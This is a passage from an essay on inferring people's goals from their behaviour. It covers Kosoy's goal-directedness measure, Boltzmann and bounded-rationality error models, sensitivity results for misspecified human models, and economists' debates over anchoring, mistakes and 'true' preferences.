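Another commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* proposed assuming that human values are simple and that human behaviour is quite good at fulfilling them. Armstrong answered that we would then infer the wrong values. If we favoured simplicity, we would be pushed towards concluding that people want nothing, and if we modelled "quite good" crudely, we would misread their biases. The commenter replied that the aim was only to get from meaningless values to wrong ones. A machine acting on wrong values might leave us as drugged brains in vats, which the commenter thought bad but closer to what people want than a world of paperclips. Armstrong doubted even this, and neither had a test to settle it.

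According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues built a method along these lines in 2018 to estimate the probability that a system was an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". They gave simpler utility functions a higher starting probability and assumed that an agent takes the best available action except for an occasional random one. The negated pair never arises, because this model of behaviour excludes perverse planners.

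*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests measuring competence without mentioning any particular goal. Some achievements, such as harnessing energy, are useful for almost any purpose, so we can call an agent intelligent if it tends to achieve them. We then compare equally intelligent agents of the same design and look for differences that resemble goals. If one fills the world with paperclips and another with staples, those are presumably their goals. The post acknowledges that the method may not find anything so tidy in a mouse, whose brain may contain no final goal. An agent that tries to die as fast as possible also counts as unintelligent, even if it is very good at dying. The score depends only on behaviour, so it is the same whether we say that the first agent loves paperclips or that it hates them and is perfectly perverse. To infer its goal, we have to assume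 that a competent agent wants what it brings about.

The most developed proposal is Vanessa Kosoy's, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, and thinks that we can ascribe utility functions on the basis of behaviour alone if the behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. When we know the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, her measure is

g₀(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

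where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the standard of U. For each candidate goal, we find the simplest policy that would achieve as much as the agent does, and subtract the complexity of the goal. The best candidates are the goals with the largest difference. A full version of the measure also searches over the agent's beliefs, and subtracts their complexity too.

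Suppose that a chess program wins every game, that it takes 50,000 bits to describe, and that no simpler program does as well. With invented but consistent figures, the calculation might go like this:

| Candidate goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits for the simplest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 |
| Lose | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |
| Play exactly these moves | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
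| Nothing matters | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Kosoy's measure gives the sensible answer here. A goal copied from the policy scores about zero because it is as complex as the policy itself. The goal of losing scores below zero because almost any other policy, such as always playing the first legal move, achieves it at least as well as the program does.

Kosoy's measure assumes that an agent's goal is something it is unusually good at achieving, so it could never identify an anti-rational agent. Applied to Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy man, who reliably minimises his own happiness, it would imply that he wants to be miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept the whole calculation and say that Kosoy has supplied one of the normative assumptions they asked for. I think they would be right, though the assumption is attractive and much less specific than a list of human biases.

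A commenter also raised the technical difficulty that explicit optimisation can be very simple to describe. If computing time doesn't count, a program that searches every possible continuation of a chess game is hardly longer than the rules of chess, so the 50,000 bits in the table would shrink to little more than 1,000 and winning would score almost nothing. Kosoy agreed, and said she regards this version as a toy model and that a realistic one would have to count computing time.

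She had also conjectured that two utility functions must be equivalent if the same policy is ideal for both. Equivalent here means roughly that they differ only in scale and zero point within any small region of possible histories. Another commenter asked about a program that plays Go, whose best strategy shouldn't change if we slightly lowered the value of some strange position it never reaches. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as stated was false, because we can set the utility to zero after any action the agent never takes. She suggested that a weaker version might survive.

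People's mistakes raise a further problem. If eating snacks is a mistake for Ruth, a rival policy can skip them, do worse elsewhere and still match her overall. This makes it easier for a simple policy to do as well as she does, so the measure will tend to classify the habit as a taste unless the taste takes longer to state. Kosoy expects that we could recover a utility function more or less perfectly only in the limit of an ideal agent, who would need no help in pursuing it. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of a more capable helper.

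## Optimisers with error terms

Most researchers who infer goals from behaviour limit the planners they consider by assuming that a person pursues her goal fairly competently. They then add an error model that specifies how she departs from the best way of pursuing it. This model determines which of her actions count as evidence of what she wants and which as mistakes.

### Noise and bias

For Ruth, eating a snack is worth −2 overall (+1 today and −3 tomorrow) and skipping it is worth 0. An idealised agent with these utilities never eats. A noisy optimiser weighs the utilities correctly but sometimes chooses the worse option, more often when the difference in utility is small. With a moderate amount of noise, it eats about 12 per cent of the time. A biased optimiser errs consistently in one direction. If Ruth ignores tomorrow, she always eats, and with the same amount of noise added, she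 eats about 73 per cent of the time.

Noise alone makes someone choose the worse of two options at most half the time. If we see Ruth eat nine snacks out of ten and our error model contains only noise, we have to conclude that eating is better for her than skipping. Watching her for longer makes us more confident of this. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

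### Boltzmann rationality

The standard model of noise is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its formula from physics. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β measures how closely choices follow utilities. (The figures for Ruth above use β = 1.) If someone assigns 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to juice, the formula gives these probabilities:

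| β | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| −5 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

When β is large, the agent is nearly optimal. When β is 0, it ignores its utilities and chooses at random. When β is negative, it favours options with lower utility, and a large negative β makes it almost perfectly anti-rational. Researchers seldom consider negative values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe β as running from 0 to infinity, and Evans and colleagues give their own version of the parameter the same range.

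When one choice leads to another, the effect of a negative β depends on how U(a) is defined. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the common definition, on which U(a) is the best total the agent could still obtain after a. A large negative β then produces the agent that ended up with 3 when it would have preferred 0, because it minimised at each choice while expecting to maximise later. Evans and colleagues instead value each action by what the agent will actually do afterwards, so the same β produces the consistent minimiser that takes 0. On their definition, changing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so this version of the model does contain the negated pair.

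### What an 80 per cent preference shows

Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β[U(A) − U(B)]) = 4,

so β times the difference in utility is ln 4, or about 1.39. Like the ratio of payoffs to temperature in Virk and colleagues' games, this product is all that her choices fix. If β is 1, A is better for her by 1.39. If β is 2, A is better by 0.69. If β is −1, A is worse for her by 1.39, and she picks the option she likes less four times out of five.

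The choice between 1 and 2 hardly matters, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If she also chooses B over C 60 per cent of the time, β times the difference in utility between B and C is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap between A and B is then about 3.4 times the gap between B and C for any positive β. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains a general proof that an observer who assumes the wrong β still arrives at a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. This requires the observer to have the sign of β right and β to stay the same across choices. If she picks snacks carelessly (β = 1) and flats carefully (β = 10), an 80 per cent preference means a difference in utility of 1.39 between snacks but only 0.14 between flats. An observer who assumed a single β would infer equal differences.

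We could break the tie with a task whose goal we know. Suppose we pay her £1 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right, and she presses left 80 per cent of the time. If her utility is the number of pounds she gets, β is 1.39, and A must be better than B by 1. This assumes that she wants the money, that she doesn't care about anything else in the task, and that she is equally careful when choosing between A and B. Someone who disliked money and had a β of −1.39 would also press left 80 per cent of the time. The task therefore replaces one assumption about what she wants with another, but it is still worth doing because we can be surer that people like money than that they like A.

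*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries the same approach with a whole planner in place of a single number. The simulated agents moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how an agent planned in grids with known rewards, then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour in new grids. In another version, they supplied no known rewards and instead pushed the network towards optimal planning, because they needed some push of this kind to exclude the negated pair.

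Learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned less precisely than an exact algorithm, and this reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce this loss. Even with a better network, the method would still rely on the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method also has to start from cases where somebody already knows the rewards.

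### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argues that whether a machine can do better than the person it learns from depends entirely on its error model. A program that has watched a mediocre chess player for years and can predict all her moves can play exactly as well as she does, blunders included. A more accurate program would only copy the blunders more faithfully. To play better than she does on her behalf, the program has to treat the loss of her queen as a mistake rather than something she wanted. It needs the error model to determine which parts of her policy to keep and which to discard.

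Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power, know a person's complete policy, and have to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it is far from solved. Engineers normally choose the model that predicts best, but predictive accuracy can't separate a person's aims from her mistakes. Christiano also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any simpler than describing their behaviour in full. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, but reproductive success isn't the goal we are trying to infer.

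Christiano's argument allows that simple error models can succeed in narrow domains. A driver going from one place to another behaves fairly rationally, and a simple model of noise captures most of the departures from rationality. This fits the good results that Rawat and Rust report for route recommendations. Christiano thinks such a model probably won't be adequate for designing a city or running a company.

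Assuming the wrong goal can even give better predictions than assuming the right one. Steinhardt and Evans, in an online essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. If we assume that she enjoys boring tasks, we will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. We may do worse if we identify her real goal but slightly misunderstand how the work leads to it. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the details of her work to reveal its purpose, but they point to a case from language research where a similar hope failed. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

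### Limited computation and temptation

A natural reply to Christiano is that limited computation causes many human errors. Suppose someone has to say whether a distant digit of pi is even, and will lose a foot if she is wrong. She guesses wrong. An observer who assumed that people are perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose the foot. An observer who assumed that she can do only so much arithmetic would ignore this case and look at easier ones, such as whether she shoots herself in the foot when handed a gun.

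Modelling people as reasoners with limited computation improves on random noise because it predicts where mistakes will occur. Christiano agrees that people have limited resources, but thinks the open question is how to describe the limits. We would have to decide in advance which shortcuts people take and which goals are plausible, and those decisions would largely determine which goals we infer. Limited computation also doesn't explain every apparent mistake, since Ruth may know that the snack will give her a stomach ache and eat it anyway.

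In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an error model of this type and compared its conclusions with those of human observers. Their simulated agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the plan, and plans again. It occasionally does something it didn't intend, and it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

In their first experiment, 18 people watched an agent walk through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. The observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A Boltzmann model instead shifted towards the yellow gem as the agent's goal, because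 that was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. An agent that had planned the whole route to the red gem would not have wasted its key. Across 16 sequences, the full model's conclusions had a correlation of 0.87 with the observers'.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", the observers thought it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away. The correlation for the full model was 0.86.

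These experiments make a good case for distinguishing several kinds of mistake, at least as a theory of how people interpret one another. The Boltzmann noise model also matched the observers closely when the agent's bad plans wasted only a move or two. However, the task was easier than Christiano's problem because the observers and the models both started from a short list of possible goals, which did not include getting stuck behind a door.

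Evans and colleagues studied temptation using a model called hyperbolic discounting. Its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts as 3.23 and $110 in 31 days as 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind when day 30 arrives. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take precautions.

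Evans and colleagues imagine an agent walking to a vegetarian café it prefers to a doughnut shop. A naive agent takes the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers then consider an agent that ended up at a doughnut shop on two walks and reached the café by the long route on a third. The agent seems to prefer doughnuts if we only count visits, and a model with noise but no temptation gives the same result. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because only an agent avoiding temptation has much reason to take the long route.

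Of the 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent agreed that the agent preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split given the reported margin of 7 percentage points either way. In another experiment, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it, but they had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café best. When another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence, they mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. So people do use the model's categories, though temptation isn't always the first they think of. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need some standard other than human judgement, since agreement with human judgement shows only that a model interprets people as other people do.

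Steinhardt and Evans give a case in which allowing for temptation matters more. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes it on the last. A rational agent would do it on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. After Alice has waited six days, an observer who allows only for noise is almost certain that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, he has to attribute all her behaviour to noise, and his estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

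### When irrationality helps

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer has the right error model. A rational agent chooses A whether A is better than B by 1 or by 100. A Boltzmann agent with a β of 1 chooses A 73 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so an observer who knows β can learn from its choices how much better A is.

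They found a similar effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, which gave different weights to considerations such as speed. When she looked seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one she had. His remaining uncertainty was 1.383, compared with ln 4, or 1.386, for total ignorance between the four. When she looked only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. The observer's uncertainty fell to 0.690, about the same as if he had narrowed the four possibilities down to two.

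*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports the related result that, when a person has to trade one kind of mistake against another, her preferences are easier to identify if the facts are less certain. If a doctor always knows who is ill, she treats the ill and nobody else, however bad she considers each mistake. If she is unsure, and treats anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of being ill, we can infer that she considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

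These benefits depend on the observer knowing what kind of irrationality he is dealing with. Chan and colleagues also simulated agents with systematic biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality. His conclusions were sometimes worse than his initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes that it compared the two will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, or more.

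In many cases the observer did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption if he identified the type of bias, even when he misjudged its strength. Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because they could not have checked their conclusions about real people without already knowing what those people wanted. Their experiments therefore show how valuable a roughly correct error model would be, but not how to identify one.

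### When a small error about behaviour is a small error about the goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead an observer to infer a completely wrong goal. This matters because no model of a person will ever be exactly right. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether large or small numbers give her the highest reward. She picks 1, so the observer concludes that large numbers do. In fact small numbers do, but she vastly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is tiny, her policy is almost identical to the one the observer assumed, yet his estimate of θ is wrong by nearly its whole range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur exactly in the choices the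 observer happens to see.

They also proved a reassuring result. If certain conditions hold, then on average

(error about θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed policy diverges from the real one, and c is a positive constant that depends on the situation. Halving D therefore halves the bound. The main condition is roughly that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a grid of nine squares that violates it, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

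Their experiments were encouraging too. In simulated mazes, the error in the inferred goal stayed small when the assumed policy was close to the real one. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers' estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as they made their model of the players more accurate. In every experiment, though, the observer had to find only a single number, either the value of a destination or the position of a landing pad, and in Lunar Lander the observer already knew that the players wanted to land.

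Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 and coffee −0.01. Swapping the two values reverses the preference but changes each number by only 0.02. Multiplying both by a thousand makes them 10 and −10 but leaves the preference unchanged. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one function is the negative of the other.

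With this distance, they prove that small errors about behaviour guarantee small errors about the goal if and only if very different goals always produce noticeably different behaviour. They also prove that no continuous planner meets this condition. A planner is continuous if tiny changes in the rewards never cause a jump in behaviour, and Boltzmann planners are continuous. For example, with a β of 1, the person choosing between tea and coffee picks tea 50.5 per cent of the time, and if we reverse the values she picks it 49.5 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to confuse a preference with its opposite. Fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't help, because most of that size might lie in amounts that cancel out, such as a bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty for leaving it.

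This problem is smaller than it seems, because the person in the example barely has a preference. If she chose tea 80 per cent of the time and we recorded 81, our estimate of β times the difference in utility would rise only from 1.39 to 1.45. The estimate becomes unreliable again near certainty, but only in size, with a change from 98.9 to 99.9 per cent raising it from 4.5 to 6.9. So for a choice between two options, a small error about behaviour is harmless if the person has a clear preference but sometimes chooses the other option, and if we are right about the form of her errors.

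Inferring rewards from long-term choices is more fragile. Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, the reward function he infers may be far from the real one. Suppose Ruth's discount factor is 0.91 but he assumes 0.90. Starting from any reward function that fits her behaviour, we can add 900 to the value of eating a snack today and subtract 1,000 from the value of what follows tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.90 the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the altered function fits her behaviour equally well and he may infer it. At her real discount factor the changes leave 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which is enough for the altered function to imply that she should avoid a snack she likes. A similar theorem covers slight errors about what her actions lead to.

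Hong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about discounting. They proved that a small error about the discount factor leads to a proportionally small bound on the error about the goal. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, which excludes alternatives like the one with 900 and 1,000. Their bound can also be very loose, so the experiments are better evidence about discounting. In a maze with five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on D is 667, although the squared error about a goal worth between 1 and 4 can't exceed 9.

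The disagreement therefore depends on how many goals we are prepared to consider. A slightly wrong error model will probably do little harm if we know almost everything about what a person wants and need only one more number, but it can be disastrous if we allow any reward function. Nobody believes that Ruth's snack is worth 900 and its consequences −1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as we don't exclude the true one. The limits on regret that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026 are another way to narrow the possibilities.

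Both approaches need an assumption about the sign of β. If we get the sign wrong, we can make perfect predictions and still have an error of 1 about the goal, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale.

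## Biased people and the idea of true preferences

An error model treats a biased person as a rational agent with errors added. This is true of simulated agents, because their programmers wrote both the utility function and the errors. But nobody wrote a utility function for real people, and psychologists have found that some of their choices are hard to trace back to one.

### Bids that follow a random number

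In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students first turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Either answer could commit them to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest. The table gives the average bids of the students whose digits were in the lowest and highest fifths of the group.

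| Product | Lowest fifth of digits | Highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call a number that influences a judgement in this way an anchor. Later studies found smaller effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and people's valuations, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. The average was about 0.2 when the anchor was openly random. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) reports very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The table probably exaggerates the typical effect, since each column represents only about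 eleven students, but irrelevant numbers do seem to have some influence.

Ariely and colleagues also tested whether people are simply unsure what products are like. They played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, mostly students, and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked each person for the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The people who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Everyone had just heard the noise, so not knowing what it was like can't explain the gap. A replication discussed on the research blog Data Colada found a gap of 29 per cent, about half the size of the original.

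Within each group the answers were orderly. People wanted more money for a longer noise, and over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper starts with only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, she might say either yes or no to the average wine at $25. If she says yes, then to be consistent she must value both wines above $25, and the rare one more highly. Someone who remembered all her past choices and avoided contradicting them would pass the economists' tests of consistency, even if she started with no definite value in mind.

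### Bias or odd taste

We could still describe the students as rational. If the utility of a keyboard depends on the last price the buyer considered, every bid in the table is optimal, just as circling the chair leg was optimal for the vacuum cleaner. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that students receive their numbers at random, so those with high digits can't have had different tastes to begin with. This doesn't refute the description, because thinking about $80 may have made them like keyboards more.

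We call the effect a bias because we judge that two digits of a social security number are no reason to value a keyboard more highly. Almost everyone would agree, probably including the students. Broome thought we needed judgements of this kind before we could divide up outcomes. If the same person would bid $16 after one number and $56 after another, the judgement implies that at least one bid is wrong, but not which one. Ariely and colleagues say that their results make little sense unless we distinguish "revealed" from "true" preferences. But if a shopper starts with only a range of prices, she may have no true price to compare her bids with.

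### Bets that reveal a mistake

Economists who hope to recover true preferences need more than choices to work with. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that this applies even to perfectly rational people, and give a deliberately extreme example. A woman chooses cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice. But her utility may depend on what she could have chosen as well as on what she gets, in this order:

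u(death, no alternative) > u(cake, death available) > u(death, cake available).

She would then be best off if somebody imposed death on her. We can't test this by asking whether she would like to have the choice, because her answer could still get her cake. Nobody believes this description of her, but it fits everything she does, so we reject it because of what we assume about death.

Given that economists always need some assumptions of this kind, Kőszegi and Rabin propose choosing ones that make mistakes visible. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, illustrate this with bets on a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, a bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 1 − r. If it lands heads, a bet on heads wins a dollar with probability r. To someone who thinks that tails has probability p, the bets are equally good when

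p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r,

which is true when r = p. We can therefore vary r until she doesn't mind which bet she has, and the result is her belief about tails. In the example, it is 0.5 when she has seen no flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. The coin is fair, so her last two beliefs are false. She has fallen for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of heads, tails is "due".

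The inference assumes that she wants the dollar, and wants it equally whichever way the coin lands. Without the first assumption, her choices would also fit the negated pair, in which she wants to lose money and bets against that preference. Without the second, we could say that she has no false beliefs and simply enjoys betting on a change, a preference that Kőszegi and Rabin call "wacky". They prefer to attribute a mistake to her because it helps explain her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. After six tails she has the opposite preference, and when she has seen no flips she is indifferent. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she is trying to get blueberries, so we can infer that she likes them more than huckleberries. We could not infer which fruit she likes more if her tastes could vary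 with the coin.

A helper can also use knowledge of her mistake to make her better off. In another example from Kőszegi and Rabin, coin A has landed heads three times in a row. She can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second because she expects tails, although it is worth $102.50 on average and the first is worth $105. Coin B is new, and she can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or one that pays $84 on heads and $120 on tails. She has no false belief about this coin, so she takes the first bet, which is worth $104.50. She therefore does $2 better on average with coin B, even though its bets pay slightly less. If asked to choose a coin, she might well have picked A, because it pays more and she thinks she can predict it.

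This is about as strong as a case for calling something a mistake can be. The method is harder to apply to the keyboard. We can check a belief about a coin against how often the coin lands tails, but there is no comparable fact about what a keyboard is worth to someone.

### Judging welfare from choices alone

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without true preferences. On their view, an adviser should follow a person's choices because they are her choices, whatever mental states lie behind them. They distinguish the options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as an anchor or the order of a list. One option is unambiguously better than another if she never chooses the second, under any conditions, when the first is available.

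A student might pay up to $16 for the keyboard after a low anchor and up to $56 after a high one. If it costs $10, she buys it whatever the anchor, so she is better off with it. If it costs $60, she never buys it, so she is better off without it. If it costs $30, her choice depends on the anchor, and the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better off with it.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these verdicts never form a cycle, provided that we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that no other criterion can make more distinctions without sometimes overruling her choices. If her inconsistencies are small, the verdicts are close to those of ordinary revealed preference.

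When choices conflict, however, the criterion does not provide the judgements that economists wanted true preferences for. Suppose someone picks fruit for tomorrow's lunch, but would pick cake if she chose at lunchtime. One adviser might trust the earlier choice because temptation didn't affect it, while another might trust the later one because only then could she fully appreciate the cake. We could ask her which choice should count, but she would have to answer before lunch, so her answer would be another choice made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity. If we think one choice is better evidence of what is good for her, they want us to say why.

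The criterion does worse with people who are consistently perverse. Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy man always chooses whatever makes him most miserable, so by this criterion misery is unambiguously best for him.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to disregard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Their reaction when they notice a car shows that they don't want to be run over. On this account, a mistake is a choice made under a misunderstanding and contradicted by choices made without one. A test of knowledge or even a brain scan can provide evidence of the misunderstanding, but that evidence only helps to determine which choices count. An economist might disregard all of the unhappy man's choices because of a fault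 in his brain, but would then have none left to follow. When all of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making works properly. But we would have to know how those people resemble the unhappy man, and we can't tell from his behaviour whether he shares their taste for happiness.

Someone also has to decide which features of a choice belong to the option and which are conditions. Bernheim and Rangel count a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when another person made the choice, as the colour of a car would. Other features are conditions, such as having just thought about one's social security number. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere.

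### The rational agent inside

Many economists have tried to identify what people would prefer if they weren't biased. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better decisions, say they want to make people better off by their own standards, by which they mean what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, faults in the shell distort the agent's information and interfere with its decisions, and if we corrected them, the person would act on consistent preferences.

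Infante and colleagues argue that no one has shown that better reasoning would make people's preferences consistent, though they don't deny that people reason badly. In Sunstein and Thaler's example, cafeteria customers tend to choose whichever food is displayed most prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that contains all published information. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would depend on the display.

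He knows how much healthier the fruit would be and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, in which case he can't work out which is better overall, even by reasoning perfectly. Like Joe, he is still inclined to take whatever is at the front. If he does, he hasn't overlooked a fact or made an error of logic. He also doesn't lack self-control, because he hasn't concluded that he should do anything else. So he may choose just as Joe does, and correcting Joe's errors might not remove the effect of the display.

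If rationality required a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent any that were missing. As Infante and colleagues say, a preference that an imaginary person would have to invent is hardly something we can discover in Joe. Somebody could profit from Joe by rearranging the counter, because he will pay a little extra for whichever food is at the front. But being safe from such money pumps doesn't require consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues give the example of someone who never exchanges anything. Nobody can exploit her through trade, yet what she ends up with depends on what she happened to start with.

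The same objection applies to a more mathematical way of finding true preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient from the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, then replacing those weights with the true probabilities. The Allais paradox illustrates the distortion. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. The model can explain both choices if people give much more weight to the difference between 99 and 100 per cent than to the difference between 10 and 11 per cent.

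Infante and colleagues ask where the mistake is. The experimenter tells people the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly. They behave as if they held false beliefs about the probabilities and maximised expected utility, but nobody has shown that they reason this way. The gambler's fallacy is different because we can describe it as a false belief without supposing that the gambler does any elaborate calculation.

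### What defenders can say

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose example of Romeo showed that choices depend on beliefs, has defended the search for true preferences. On Infante and colleagues' account of his view, a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered, so it can rest on bad reasoning. SuperReasoner knows that position is irrelevant, so he can't judge that cake is better than fruit when the cake is at the front and worse when the cake is at the back. At most, the thought experiment shows that a perfect reasoner might have no preference between cake and fruit and choose according to the display, not that he could have inconsistent preferences.

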